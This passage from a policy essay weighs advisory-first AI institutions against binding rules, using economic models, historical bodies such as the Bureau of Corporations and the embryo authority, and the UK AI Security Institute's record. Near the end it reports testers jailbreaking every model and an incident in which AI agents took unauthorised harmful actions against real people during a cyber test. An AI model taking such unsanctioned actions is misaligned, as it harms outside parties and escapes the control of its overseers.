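Since μ falls over time and the new technology keeps improving, every sector eventually switches unless the disaster comes first. The least dangerous sectors switch first, and adoption typically starts slowly and then speeds up. Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with a starting μ of 20 percent, an expected wait of 20 years for a disaster if one is coming, and a 50 percent chance of being trapped. Full adoption then takes about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 if it grows at 3.8 percent.

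A better technology should spread more slowly, for two reasons. Faster growth also makes the damage grow faster, and when future gains are very large, a short delay gives up only a small part of them. If the damage would be smaller than the technology's output, faster growth instead justifies wider use.

In the model, private firms adopt the technology too fast because they bear only part of the damage. Gollier and Treich (2003) likewise explain why precautionary policies are unlikely to emerge in a competitive economy. Acemoglu and Lensman consider two remedies. The first is a tax on use, which can fully correct the problem if the government sets a different rate for each sector. A single rate can't change the order in which sectors adopt, which is a serious limitation if the uses that harm society most do little harm to the firms that profit from them, as may happen with disinformation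 on social media. The second is a "regulatory sandbox", which leaves the less harmful sectors free and bars the rest from using the technology until a set date. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that if firms bear less than the full damage, some sandbox always improves on leaving them alone.

This reverses the advisory-first sequence. The government restricts the most dangerous uses at the start, before anyone knows whether a disaster is coming, and relaxes the restrictions as years pass without one. It therefore needs coercive powers from the first day. But it also has to know roughly which sectors are most dangerous, which, according to the information problem, is part of what nobody knows. Acemoglu and Lensman think it is reasonable to assume some such knowledge. They point to the EU's AI Act, then still a proposal, which regulates systems according to whether their intended use is high-risk.

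The model can't represent an AI-driven economic explosion, because it requires growth to stay below the discount rate, which was 4 percent in the illustration. Learning in the model is also slow. By the formula for μ, with the same starting values, ten years without a disaster reduce its estimated probability from 20 percent to about 13 percent, and four years reduce it only to 17 percent. Anyone with short timelines would learn little by watching for a disaster and would have to rely on tests that find problems sooner. The model leaves out such tests, and it assumes that people learn equally fast however widely firms use the technology. If some harms appear only through use, as critics of advisory-first policy believe, slower adoption also means slower learning. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge this and suggest that it might justify experiments in a few sectors.

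### Costs that multiply

Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, are more worried about delay. They treat AI systems and their surroundings as a complex system, in which many parts influence one another and a small fault can spread. They argue that when a risk can spread quickly, the costs of postponing action are "often multiplicative", while those of acting early are "often linear and additive".

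Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a fault in a widely used AI system does 1 unit of damage in the first month, and that the damage doubles each month as the fault spreads to connected systems. A safeguard costs 2 units a month. In the seventh month alone the fault does 64 units of damage, while the safeguard has cost 14 units in total. If the fault never spreads, the damage stays at 1 unit a month and the safeguard costs twice as much as it saves.

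Kolt and colleagues compare this with a pandemic, where closing borders works much better before the disease has spread. The case for intervention can therefore weaken while the evidence improves. They recommend that regulators act on incomplete information, for instance by tightening safety standards when interim results from adversarial tests reveal a dangerous capability.

Kolt and colleagues argue by comparison with other complex systems, and they neither build a formal model nor measure the costs. Their argument is strongest for harms that spread between connected systems, such as failures in AI that controls power or water supplies. It applies much less to a biased hiring tool used by a single employer, and they agree that the degree of interconnection is a central consideration. The costs of early action also don't always simply add up. A rule that keeps a productive technology out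 of use forgoes growth, which compounds. Costs do simply add up for an extra safeguard on a released product, which is the example they give, but not necessarily for a ban.

### A worked example

None of these models directly compares an advisory body with a regulator, but a short calculation with invented numbers can. Suppose a new technology has a 0.2 probability of being dangerous, and a dangerous technology causes 100 units of harm if uncontrolled. Timely control prevents 90 percent of that harm. Binding rules on a safe technology cause a loss of 10 units, because they hold it back needlessly.

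A government can do nothing or choose one of three policies. It can impose binding rules now. It can create only an advisory body, at a cost of 1, in which case coercive powers arrive in time with probability q if danger appears. Or it can create the same body and also enact dormant powers, which are coercive powers that officials may use only once a stated condition is met. The dormant powers cost 2 more, for drafting, staff and the caution they cause among investors, and officials use them in time with probability 0.9 if danger appears.

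| Policy | Loss if safe | Loss if dangerous | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 100 | 20 |
| Binding rules now | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Advisory body | 1 | 101 − 90q | 21 − 18q |
| Advisory body with dormant powers | 3 | 22 | 6.8 |

The expected loss is 0.8 times the loss if safe plus 0.2 times the loss if dangerous. For the advisory body, powers that arrive in time remove 90 of the 100 units of harm, so on average they remove 90q. If they never arrive in time, q is 0 and the expected loss is 21, slightly worse than doing nothing. If they always do, the expected loss is 3, the best result available.

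Advisory-first beats binding rules when 21 − 18q is less than 10, which means q, the chance of legislating in time, must exceed 0.61. It beats dormant powers when 21 − 18q is less than 6.8, which means q must exceed 0.79. A government that is fairly sure of legislating in time should therefore choose the advisory body alone. If it thinks the chance is about even, it should enact dormant powers.

The advantage of dormant powers depends on their low cost. They do worse than binding rules if they cost over 5.2 more than the advisory body. If they cost 6 more instead of 2, their expected loss rises to 10.8, compared with 10 for binding rules, and advisory-first beats dormant powers whenever q is above 0.57.

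Some evidence suggests that a standing legal threat can discourage innovation. Gans (2024), in a paper on the best rate of AI adoption, cites a finding by Galasso and Luo that patenting on medical implants fell by 35 percent after it appeared that product liability might be extended. That threat involved lawsuits of uncertain reach, whereas a narrow power to delay a release might deter investors less.

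The probability of danger matters as much as the cost. If it is 0.1 instead of 0.2, advisory-first needs a q of only 0.11 to beat binding rules. If it is 0.5, advisory-first needs a q of 0.91, and binding rules also beat dormant powers, 10 to 12.5. People who agree about how governments work may therefore disagree about advisory-first institutions only because they disagree about how likely AI is to be dangerous.

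### What the models leave out

In the example, q is a single number, but powers arrive in time only if the body recognises the danger and legislators then act before it is too late. If the body recognises the danger with probability 0.8, legislators must act in time with probability at least 0.76 for advisory-first to beat binding rules, and at least 0.99 for it to beat dormant powers. The time it takes to pass laws therefore limits q, however good the science is.

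Powers also affect what a body can learn. In all these models, information arrives regardless of who holds which powers, but a real institute may depend on what developers choose to disclose. If they withhold what matters, it is less likely to recognise a danger. In *Both Eyes Open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) model companies racing to develop an AI system, where those that skip safety work go faster but risk a disaster. Some take precautions only if they see that the regulator has invested in good detection, because a company that is caught has to slow down. Without that penalty, they would lose nothing by being caught, except perhaps their reputation.

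The models also omit lobbying, although the value of waiting depends on it. A longer study gives a body more time to recognise a danger, but it also gives the industry more time to grow and resist. Suppose one year of study finds the danger with probability 0.5 and legislators then act in time with probability 0.9, so q is 0.45. The two probabilities might be 0.8 and 0.7 after three years, which raises q to 0.56, and 0.95 and 0.4 after six, which lowers it to 0.38. With these invented figures, three years is the best of the three periods but still doesn't beat binding rules. Gollier and Treich (2020), in *Precautionary principle*, warn that interested parties may exploit a lack of scientific evidence. They add that people can misuse the principle for demagogy or protectionism, so lobbying may produce bad rules as well as delay good ones.

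False alarms weaken the case for dormant powers. In the example, officials never use these powers on a safe technology. If they did so with probability 0.2, at the full cost of 10, the expected loss would rise from 6.8 to 8.4, and advisory-first would need a q of only 0.7 to do better. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4, dormant powers would be no better than binding rules. Bova and colleagues find a similar problem in their model, where regulators who deter more unsafe behaviour are also more likely to slow companies down when the risk is low. An advisory body can raise false alarms too, but legislators must agree with it before the industry bears the cost of a rule. This delay lowers q, but it also gives people time to notice some of the mistakes.

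## The history of advisory bodies that did and did not gain powers

The worked example depended on q, the chance that legislators would grant powers in time. Nobody can measure q for AI, but governments have set up bodies to study troublesome industries for more than 150 years, and regulators later replaced some of them. This section compares five such bodies: a state railway board, a federal bureau that investigated large companies, a British inquiry into embryo research, an office that advised the US Congress on technology, and a British centre for data ethics. It also discusses an old British traffic law as an example of the mistake that advocates of advisory-first institutions want to avoid.

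### A rule made too early

In 1861, Parliament allowed steam vehicles to travel at ten miles an hour on the open road and five in towns, with a crew of two. The Locomotive Act of 1865, later known as the Red Flag Act, cut these limits to four and two miles an hour and, as Solicitors Journal's *Hold your horses* recounts, required an extra man to walk at least sixty yards ahead with a red flag. An amending Act of 1878 left the speed limits unchanged. When the motor car appeared in the 1880s, the law treated it as a road locomotive, and Parliament did not free British motorists from these limits until November 1896.

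This example supports the advisory-first case about as well as any could. Legislators wrote numbers into a statute for the machines they knew, the machines changed, and the correction took 31 years. The correction was also only partial, and in 1916 Commercial Motor's *The Law of Locomotives* still gave four and two miles an hour as the legal limits for heavy locomotives.

Ignorance explains only part of the mistake. The Independent reports that the operators of horse-drawn carriages and the railways had lobbied intensely for the Act. An inquiry in 1865 might have exposed some of the lobbyists' weak claims, but it couldn't have studied a vehicle that nobody would build for another twenty years. The Act aged badly because its definition covered later machines and because only another Act could change its numbers. An expiry date would have forced Parliament to reconsider both without anyone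 having to foresee the car.

### Publicity in Massachusetts

Charles Francis Adams Jr. made his name as a writer with *A Chapter of Erie*, an account of financiers' corrupt struggle to control the Erie Railroad. By then, according to the encyclopedia entry *Adams Jr., Charles Francis (1835-1915)*, he already believed that the public should control railways through commissions of apolitical experts. He lobbied for one in Massachusetts. In 1869 the legislature created a Board of Railroad Commissioners, and the governor gave Adams one of its three seats.

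The board had very limited powers, and its duties were so general that the members had to decide what to do. They relied mainly on publicity, on the theory that railway managers would behave better if the public could see what they were doing. This is why a chapter on Adams's career is titled *Adams and the Sunshine Commission*.

Massachusetts was a favourable place to try this. The railway companies had opposed a commission, and two or three earlier attempts to create one had failed, but no single company dominated the state as some did elsewhere. The board also had able members. Nobody disputed the state's right to regulate railways, which it had reserved when it granted their concessions. A manager who ignored the commissioners therefore risked the legislature acting on their next report. That risk probably made publicity more effective.

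The board also took a long time to gain strong powers of its own. SNAC's *Massachusetts. Board of Railroad Commissioners*, an entry in a database of archival records, dates the strengthening of the board's powers over rates, equipment and service to 1911, 42 years after its creation. Two years later the legislature added telephone and telegraph companies and renamed it the Public Service Commission. The word "strengthened" implies that the board already had some say over rates before 1911, so no single date marks its change from an advisory body to one with binding powers.

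Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1887 to oversee railways that crossed state lines, rather than relying on publicity. In 1906 it gave the commission authority to replace a rate with a "reasonable" maximum when somebody complained (Winerman 2003, *The Origins of the FTC*).

### The Bureau of Corporations

The federal government took up the wider problem of monopoly late. Between 1898 and 1902, at least 303 American firms a year disappeared through mergers, and 1,208 disappeared in 1899. At least 72 of the new combinations controlled more than 40 percent of their industry. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibited restraints of trade, but it was still unclear whether the Act covered mergers when Theodore Roosevelt became President in 1901. Roosevelt thought large companies were mostly efficient and wanted to supervise them instead of breaking them up. As a first step, he obtained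 the Bureau of Corporations in February 1903.

*An Act To establish the Department of Commerce and Labor* (1903) allowed the Bureau's commissioner to investigate any company in interstate or foreign commerce, except railways and other common carriers, and to compel testimony and documents. The findings went to the President, who decided how much to publish. The Bureau could not order a company to change its conduct, but its power to compel information gave it more authority at the start than AISI has. It is therefore an imperfect precedent for a body that needs consent to run its tests.

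Critics found the Bureau's first report, on the meat-packers, dry. A more serious problem arose when Roosevelt had the Bureau share its files with government lawyers who were prosecuting the same companies. In 1906 a court ruled that the Bureau, which had the power to compel testimony, had in effect forced the individual defendants to supply the information. The court gave them immunity, and the government lost part of its case.

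The report on petroleum, also from 1906, was much more successful. The Bureau found that railways were giving substantial secret discounts on oil shipments, even though the law already forbade them. In a statement marking the Bureau's centenary, the Federal Trade Commission (2003) records that the Bureau's recommendations became part of the Hepburn Act of 1906, and that its work on the oil industry helped the government prosecute Standard Oil. Here evidence led to law within months, as it should under the advisory-first argument. But the investigators had found a specific gap, and Congress could close it by amending the law on railways, which it already regulated.

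The Bureau was much less successful at obtaining powers for itself. In its 1904 annual report, it suggested that the government might license companies engaged in interstate commerce. Under a milder bill in 1908, companies would register and submit their contracts and mergers to the Bureau, which could disapprove them. Registered companies would get gentler treatment under the Sherman Act. The bill met intense opposition, and Roosevelt soon retreated.

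Meanwhile the Bureau's leaders had grown close to some of the companies they studied. In 1905 Commissioner James Garfield arranged a meeting at which Roosevelt and the head of U.S. Steel reached a "gentlemen's agreement" that let the company fix problems without a court order. The agreement was later extended to International Harvester, another company in J.P. Morgan's group. When the Attorney General considered suing International Harvester in 1907, Garfield's successor, Herbert Knox Smith, raised the "practical question" that the Morgan interests supported the administration's policy. Roosevelt told the Attorney General not to sue without his clearance. By 1911 Smith was arguing against converting the advisory body he led into one with powers. Winerman found a letter from that year in which Smith reported that he had talked a senator out of giving a proposed new commission power to direct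 industrial companies.

### How the Federal Trade Commission got its powers

Two events outside the Bureau reopened the question. In 1911 the Supreme Court broke up Standard Oil but also ruled that the Sherman Act prohibited only unreasonable restraints of trade, which alarmed people who wanted strict enforcement. Monopoly then became a central issue in the 1912 presidential election. The winner, Woodrow Wilson, had promised laws that would define each offence exactly and punish individual executives. In January 1914 he also asked Congress for a commission, but even after eleven years of the Bureau's work he wanted it only to investigate and advise, without coercive powers.

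The House prepared a bill for a slightly expanded Bureau, independent of the President. Harry Covington, the Democrat in charge of the bill, promised "pitiless publicity". Victor Murdock, who led the small Progressive Party group, mocked the proposed agency as one that could hunt in the "trust jungles" only with a camera. His amendment to let the agency issue orders against unfair competition lost by 49 votes to 14.

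Wilson's other plan, to define illegal conduct exactly, was failing. Businesses found the definitions his allies wrote no clearer than the old law, and small firms feared that the criminal penalties would fall on them. In March, Wilson conceded that some definitions might create uncertainty where the law had become clear. George Rublee, a wealthy lawyer who was helping Wilson's adviser Louis Brandeis without pay, had drafted an alternative, a commission with a general power to stop unfair competition. The Attorney General discouraged him, and the Commissioner of Corporations was unenthusiastic. Rublee bypassed them both and put the case to Wilson on 21 May. The House passed its weak bill on 5 June, and by 13 June the Senate had a version that included the power Rublee proposed.

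The result became law on 26 September 1914, about four months after that meeting. Under the *Federal Trade Commission* act (1914), the Bureau would cease to exist once the new commission had organised itself, and the commission would continue the Bureau's pending investigations.

Winerman is a lawyer at the commission, but his account of its origins doesn't flatter it. He attributes Wilson's change of mind to the troubled definitions bill, a worsening recession, the approaching congressional elections and the chance to win over Roosevelt's supporters. The Bureau's reports had informed the debate for years, and two of its former commissioners had helped to draft Murdock's proposal, but no new finding changed Wilson's mind. Congress tried to define exactly what companies should not do, found that it couldn't, and gave an agency a broad power instead. Under the advisory-first argument, such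 ignorance is a reason to withhold powers.

The new powers had serious gaps. Until 1938, if a company disobeyed one of the commission's orders, the commission could only go to court for an injunction. The companion Clayton Act covered mergers by purchase of shares but not by purchase of factories and other assets, a gap Congress closed in 1950. James McReynolds, the Attorney General who had discouraged Rublee, joined the Supreme Court and rejected the commission's position in whole or large part in each of its first eight cases. The great merger wave had also peaked before the Bureau opened, so the commission received its powers after mergers had already reshaped the economy.

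### Embryo research in Britain

The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body, was born in England in July 1978. In 1982, amid "public excitement and concern", the government appointed a committee of inquiry under the philosopher Mary Warnock. Its 1984 report recommended a statutory authority to license fertility treatment and embryo research, according to AIM25, a catalogue of archives in the London area. The committee gave the embryo a special moral status and proposed banning research on it after fourteen days.

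In March 1985, before Parliament passed the statute, the Medical Research Council, a public research funder, and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists, a professional body, founded a Voluntary Licensing Authority as an interim measure. A minister told Parliament that the Council would pay for it out of its existing grant and that the cost was likely to be modest (Hansard, 1985). No law required anyone to hold one of the authority's licences. The health department said it had "noted with interest" the authority's first annual report (Hansard, 1986).

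Parliament was already considering a much harsher law. *How did we get here*, from the fertility and genetics charity Progress Educational Trust, describes a bill that the MP Enoch Powell brought forward while the voluntary authority was being formed. The bill would have made it a crime to possess a human embryo except to transfer it to a patient, and doctors would have needed a government minister's authority to fertilise an egg. Opponents of abortion withdrew many of their own bills to improve its chances, and it passed its second reading in February 1985. It never became law, but supporters of research could see how Parliament was likely to vote. The Scientist's *UK Embryo Research Law Is Now in Embryo* reported that, judging by earlier votes, four in five MPs thought the embryo should have all the rights of a human being.

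Ministers handled this by drafting two versions of the crucial clause, one banning embryo research and one permitting it under licence, and leaving most of the votes free of party instructions. Neither version left matters to the voluntary authority. Parliament chose licensing in the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act of 1990. According to Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act (1990)*, the new Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority received powers to enforce its licences, backed by fines and prison terms of up to ten years. The online article *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority* dates its start to 1 August 1991 and calls it the first statutory body of its type in the world.

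The conversion took seven years from Warnock's recommendation and thirteen from the first birth. Of the five cases, this one comes closest to the sequence that advisory-first policy describes: an inquiry, then a body working by consent, then a regulator. The industry was a small group of clinics and laboratories. Its professional leaders accepted that they needed regulation and had good reason to prefer a regulator to Powell's bill. It also helped that the voluntary authority kept some order while Parliament argued, so little changed hands in the meantime.

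It is a weaker precedent on evidence. Parliament did not discover between 1984 and 1990 that embryo research was doing harm. People disagreed about the moral status of an embryo, and more study could not have settled that. Hammond-Browning wrote *Ethics, embryos and evidence* (2015) because scholars had paid little attention to the facts before the committee.

The Act also shows that an early binding law need not become outdated as the Locomotive Act did. In the UK Government's *Human Tissue and Embryos (Draft) Bill* (2007), ministers wrote that the Act had worked well and had let research progress, though new procedures made a review desirable. Governments did not praise the red flag rule in this way, even though they tend to speak well of existing law. One likely reason the Act lasted better is that Parliament had created an authority which could decide on each application. Warnock's fourteen-day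 limit was also fixed, but it expressed a moral judgement and did not depend on a guess about what machines would be able to do.

### Two bodies that stayed advisory

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to advise its members. Kunkle (1995), in *New Challenge or the Past Revisited*, writes that the idea of technology assessment grew out of a wish to control technology's damage to the environment. But Congress founded the office mainly because members wanted technical advice from outside the executive branch. A board of six senators and six representatives, half from each party, governed it. The board first met in April 1973, as the office's *Annual Report to the Congress* (1996) records, and funding arrived that November.

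The Office of Technology Assessment produced nearly 800 reports, on subjects from energy to medicine, each requested by a congressional committee. The Scientist's *Can the Office of Technology Assessment Be Privatized* found that a report only occasionally had an identifiable effect. That may understate the office's influence, because advice can change a bill without any record of its effect. Leary (1995), in *Congress's Science Agency Prepares to Close Its Doors*, described the office as widely praised for its impartiality but little known to the public.

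In 1995 the new Republican majority in Congress was looking for savings, and the Office of Technology Assessment cost $22 million a year. Critics said it duplicated work available elsewhere, an objection members had raised when it was first proposed. The House voted to move its functions to the Congressional Research Service, with $15 million to pay for them. A senator's attempt to save the office failed 54 to 45, according to COSSA's *House, Senate Agree to Kill Technology Office* (1995). A House-Senate conference then agreed to close it altogether. It shut on 29 September, with a full-time staff of 143.

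Congress later regained some of its lost capacity for technology assessment. Sargent (2020) reports in *The Office of Technology Assessment* that the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, produced 16 assessments between 2002 and 2019. It then created a dedicated office, which it planned to expand from 49 analysts to 140.

The office was never designed to regulate anything, so its closure was not a failed attempt to turn an advisory body into a regulator. In Collingridge's terms, a body that legislators can abolish in one budget is highly corrigible, which is a merit if creating it was a mistake. But a government that postpones powers until its advisers have gathered evidence needs those advisers to still be there when the evidence comes in. Twenty-three years of well-regarded work did not save the office, and it had no legal duties that another body would have had to take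 over.

The British government made a more explicit promise about its Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which it set up in 2018 to advise on data and AI. In a consultation that June, it said it would put the centre on a statutory footing "as soon as possible" and called this critical to the centre's independence and authority. By November it was more cautious. The *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation government response to consultation* said that ministers still intended to legislate, but "at the earliest appropriate opportunity" and subject to the necessary approvals.

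The minister Margot James told the UK Parliament that the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation was not a new regulator. It would spend its first year or so advising the government and leading public debate, and would get its statutory footing when there was parliamentary time. Liam Byrne, for the Labour opposition, welcomed the centre but criticised its lack of a statutory basis and objected that voluntary codes would not stop online hate speech or data breaches, according to the UK Parliament's *World first Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation*.

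The legislation never came. It would have protected the centre's independence without giving it any power over companies, so it was a much easier step than giving the centre such power. Ministers didn't have to defeat anyone to pass it, since the opposition complained that they were doing too little. But a promise to legislate when time allows sets no deadline, and nobody outside government stood to lose much if ministers broke it. Later ministers' promises about frontier AI met a similar difficulty.

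### What the conversions had in common

The table sets the five cases side by side.

| Body | Authority at first | Resistance | Coercive powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts railroad board (1869) | Investigate and publish | Railway companies opposed creating a commission | Stronger powers over rates after 42 years |
| Bureau of Corporations (1903) | Compel information | Intense opposition to the 1908 bill; the Attorney General in 1914 | A new commission after 11 years |
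| Warnock Committee (1982) and Voluntary Licensing Authority (1985) | Inquire, then license by consent | MPs who wanted a ban | A new authority 9 years after the inquiry began |
| Office of Technology Assessment (1972) | Advise Congress | Members who wanted savings | None; closed after 23 years |
| Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (2018) | Advise ministers | Little; Labour wanted more | None |

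In both clear cases of an advisory body becoming a regulator, the people to be regulated faced a worse alternative. Embryo researchers faced a ban. American businesses in 1914 faced criminal penalties under definitions they couldn't interpret, and many supported a commission, partly because they hoped it would approve their plans in advance. Neither the technology office nor the data ethics centre had a constituency facing such a threat. This is a problem for the advisory-first position, which aims to avoid crude early law, because the threat of such law seems to have made moderate law possible.

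Someone had also worked out beforehand what the regulator should do. Warnock's committee had specified an authority with two licensing functions, and Rublee had a draft ready when Wilson's own plan failed. The Bureau's leaders had spent a decade making proposals, though Congress adopted a different one. For the British data ethics centre, there was only an intention to legislate.

A small or willing industry made the embryo case easier, but it isn't necessary, since Congress created the Federal Trade Commission when American companies were larger than ever. A scandal isn't necessary either. Standard Oil's conduct and the secret discounts helped make monopoly a national issue, but the embryo law followed a medical success that worried people. In both cases, the change from advising to holding powers depended on a political occasion, either an election or a rival bill, that had little to do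 with how much the advisers had learned.

Five cases cannot show that these conditions cause conversion. The cases are famous and were picked with their outcomes known, and any two successes will have some features in common. The list omits the many committees whose advice has been forgotten and the regulators that legislators created without an advisory stage. Even if the five had been drawn at random, two conversions would be consistent, at the 95 percent confidence level, with a true rate anywhere from about 5 to 85 percent. That range includes both thresholds for q in the worked example. The Federal Trade Commission also counts as a success here, although it was hardly in time, coming more than a decade after the merger wave.

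These cases show that a body without coercive powers can lead to one that has them, but that good evidence is not enough by itself to bring those powers. The time required also varies. Rublee's clause became law about four months after a meeting with the President, because a bill was already moving through Congress and the President wanted a result before an election. Warnock's recommendation took seven years, even though the leading scientists supported it.

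## What a body can learn without legal powers

The advisory-first argument assumes that a public body can learn what it needs to know by asking. The Bureau of Corporations could compel evidence, so its record doesn't test this assumption. Nanomaterials are a better test, because governments tried both voluntary and compulsory reporting within a few years.

### Asking firms about nanomaterials

Nanomaterials consist of particles so small, usually under 100 nanometres across, that they can behave differently from larger pieces of the same substance. By the mid-2000s manufacturers were putting them in sunscreens and coatings, but regulators didn't know which firms used which materials or how toxic those materials were. Firms had some of this information, so the easiest way to get it was to ask them.

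Britain tried voluntary reporting first. From September 2006 to September 2008, the Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs invited firms and researchers to submit whatever data they had on the nanomaterials they made or used. It received about a dozen submissions. The share of nanomaterials these covered is hard to estimate, because the department was running the scheme partly to find out what was in production. In its November 2008 report on novel materials, the Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution thought the government should make reporting compulsory.

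The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) did somewhat better with its Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program, which ran from January 2008 to December 2009. Firms could send existing data under a basic programme, or work with the agency to produce new data under an in-depth one. According to the EPA's interim report of January 2009, 29 companies and trade associations had reported on 123 materials. The agency estimated that about 90 percent of the nanomaterials likely to be on sale had not been reported. Only four companies had agreed to join the in-depth programme, and the EPA concluded that most companies were not inclined to test their materials voluntarily. It still considered the exercise partly successful, though many of the data gaps it had hoped to fill remained. In 2017 it issued a rule requiring firms to report.

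Since January 2013, France has required any business that makes, imports or distributes at least 100 grams of a nanomaterial in a year to declare it. In the first year, more than 930 businesses filed over 3,400 declarations, covering about 500,000 tonnes.

These figures exaggerate the effect of compulsion. The French count includes distributors, and the French definition covers familiar bulk products such as carbon black and silica. But these differences probably don't explain the whole gap between 29 organisations in the United States and more than 930 in France, which has a fifth of the population. Compulsion did less for the quality of the answers, which officials still have to check. ANSES, the French health and safety agency that runs the register, reviewed it in 2020 and found much of the data too poor for assessing risks.

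### Why bad news stays private

One argument in economics is that voluntary disclosure should work if customers know that every firm has tested its product. The firm with the best result publishes it. Customers then expect less of the firms that stay silent, so the firm with the next best result publishes too. This continues until only the firm with the worst result is silent, and customers can guess that its result was bad.

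The argument fails when silence has an innocent explanation. A nanomaterials firm might ignore a voluntary scheme because it had run no tests, wanted to protect a trade secret or couldn't spare the staff. Nobody could tell such a firm from one that was hiding worrying results, which had the least reason to come forward because a report might bring bad publicity, lawsuits or regulation. Firms that feared such results could also choose not to test, which may be one reason for the small response to the EPA's in-depth programme.

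Voluntary reports may be misleading as well as incomplete. Suppose that 20 of 100 firms hold unfavourable results, and that only two of them report, while half of the other 80 do. The agency receives 42 reports, of which about 5 percent are unfavourable, although the true figure is 20 percent. If twice as many firms of each kind report, the agency receives 84 reports, but the unfavourable share is still about 5 percent.

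Frontier AI suits voluntary testing better than nanomaterials did. Only a handful of companies develop the most capable models, so people notice when one of them declines to cooperate. A testing institute can also examine a model directly, so it relies less on the developer's account. The developer may learn something useful from the tests too.

### AISI's record

*Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the UK government's founding paper for AISI, argued that governments could make effective AI policy only if they came to understand the technology better. It also said that a public tester could contribute because some tests bear on national security and need very sensitive knowledge. A description of the institute given to the UK Parliament said that it would inform policymaking but not determine regulation.

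Access was a problem early on. At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, developers had agreed to let the AI Safety Institute test their models before release. By May 2024, Computer Weekly reported, the House of Commons science and technology committee was concerned by suggestions that the institute had been unable to get unreleased models. The MPs asked the government to confirm which models the institute had tested, what it had found, and whether developers had changed anything as a result. Apparently even Parliament couldn't tell from outside whether the arrangement was working. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* cites reports that three of the four major developers had failed to give the AI Safety Institute the early access to their latest models that it had asked for.

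Access then improved without a new law. Anthropic let the institute test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before releasing it in June 2024, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024). By October 2025 the institute had tested over 30 models, according to a minister's written answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). This is a respectable number for a voluntary scheme, but it includes tests done both before and after release. Nobody can compare the institute's coverage with the EPA's estimate for nanomaterials without knowing how many models the institute asked for and how early it got them.

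In December 2025 AISI published the results of two years of testing in its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*. According to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*, AISI's testers found a way around the safeguards of every system they tried. But the time they needed to find a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats a model's safety rules across many kinds of request, had risen from minutes to several hours over several generations of models. AI models completed about half of the apprentice-level cyber security tasks, up from under a tenth two years earlier. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* adds that AI systems were helping people without expert training succeed at laboratory work that had previously been beyond them.

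AISI learned all this with developers' consent, and some of the findings were unfavourable to developers and others to their critics. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through tests before release. Many of these would have been hard to find by requiring companies to submit forms, because the companies may not have known about them. Non-profits and other national institutes have also adopted Inspect, AISI's open-source testing software.

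AISI's evidence could also reach the public quickly. In December, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI systems could complete unaided was doubling about every eight months. On 15 April 2026, a week after Anthropic announced a powerful new model called Mythos, two ministers warned British businesses that such models could find and exploit weaknesses in software, work that used to require rare expertise (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026, *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats*). Tom Quinn reported that they cited recent AISI testing which suggested that AI cyber capabilities were doubling every four months. No statute could have produced that warning much faster. But the letter asked businesses to improve their defences, and nobody in the British government could have ordered Anthropic to hold the model back on the basis of AISI's tests.

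The institute continued to get early access to Anthropic's models for a time. According to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a government spokesperson told the House of Lords in June 2026 that AISI was one of only a handful of organisations with access to both Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release.

In August 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that, during one of its tests, some AI agents (models that carry out tasks with little human direction) had taken harmful actions that nobody had authorised. The institute had given several models a cyber security challenge and run it 122 times. In 10 of those runs, agents acted against real people and organisations on the internet. The report lists 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by an OpenAI model whose safeguards against cyber misuse were switched off. The institute contained the incident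 within about an hour of discovering it.

Eight months earlier, AISI had reported early signs of capabilities linked to autonomy, but only in tightly controlled experiments, and no model it tested had behaved harmfully of its own accord. The August report therefore changed the evidence on an important question, and AISI needed no legal powers to produce it. According to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, AISI accepted that the design of its own test had partly enabled the behaviour and urged caution in interpreting the results, so the numbers can't establish how often agents would act this way in ordinary use. Even so, the report shows that a body working by consent can publish facts that embarrass both its partners and itself.

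The Ada Lovelace Institute argues that tests of a general model reveal little about the safety of a product built on it, because that also depends on the product's surroundings and on how people use it. To study those factors, an institute would need companies' records of actual use and incidents. For these records AISI depends on what firms choose to report, which puts it closer to the position of the EPA in 2008.

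### Seventeen days in autumn 2026

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 for approved partners only on 1 September 2026, without first letting AISI test it. This was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release tests. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which drew on the Financial Times, reported that Anthropic had given access to similar American organisations. British officials worried about a wider protectionist trend among American companies. The Cabinet Office responded that AISI had tested OpenAI's most powerful model, GPT-6 Astra, the week before.

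Anthropic gave no public reason. None of the press accounts offers evidence that it was avoiding another critical report after AISI published its findings about Mythos 5 in August, and a better explanation soon appeared. But an institute that needs a company's permission for its next test has some reason to soften its report on the last one, even if nobody threatens it.

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them (recounted in Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The request came from the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official told Politico that the United States wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before its partners saw the models, and called this "our policy with every new frontier model".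 Yet AISI had tested Astra before its release a few weeks earlier, so either American officials had already reviewed Astra or the policy was newer than the official suggested.

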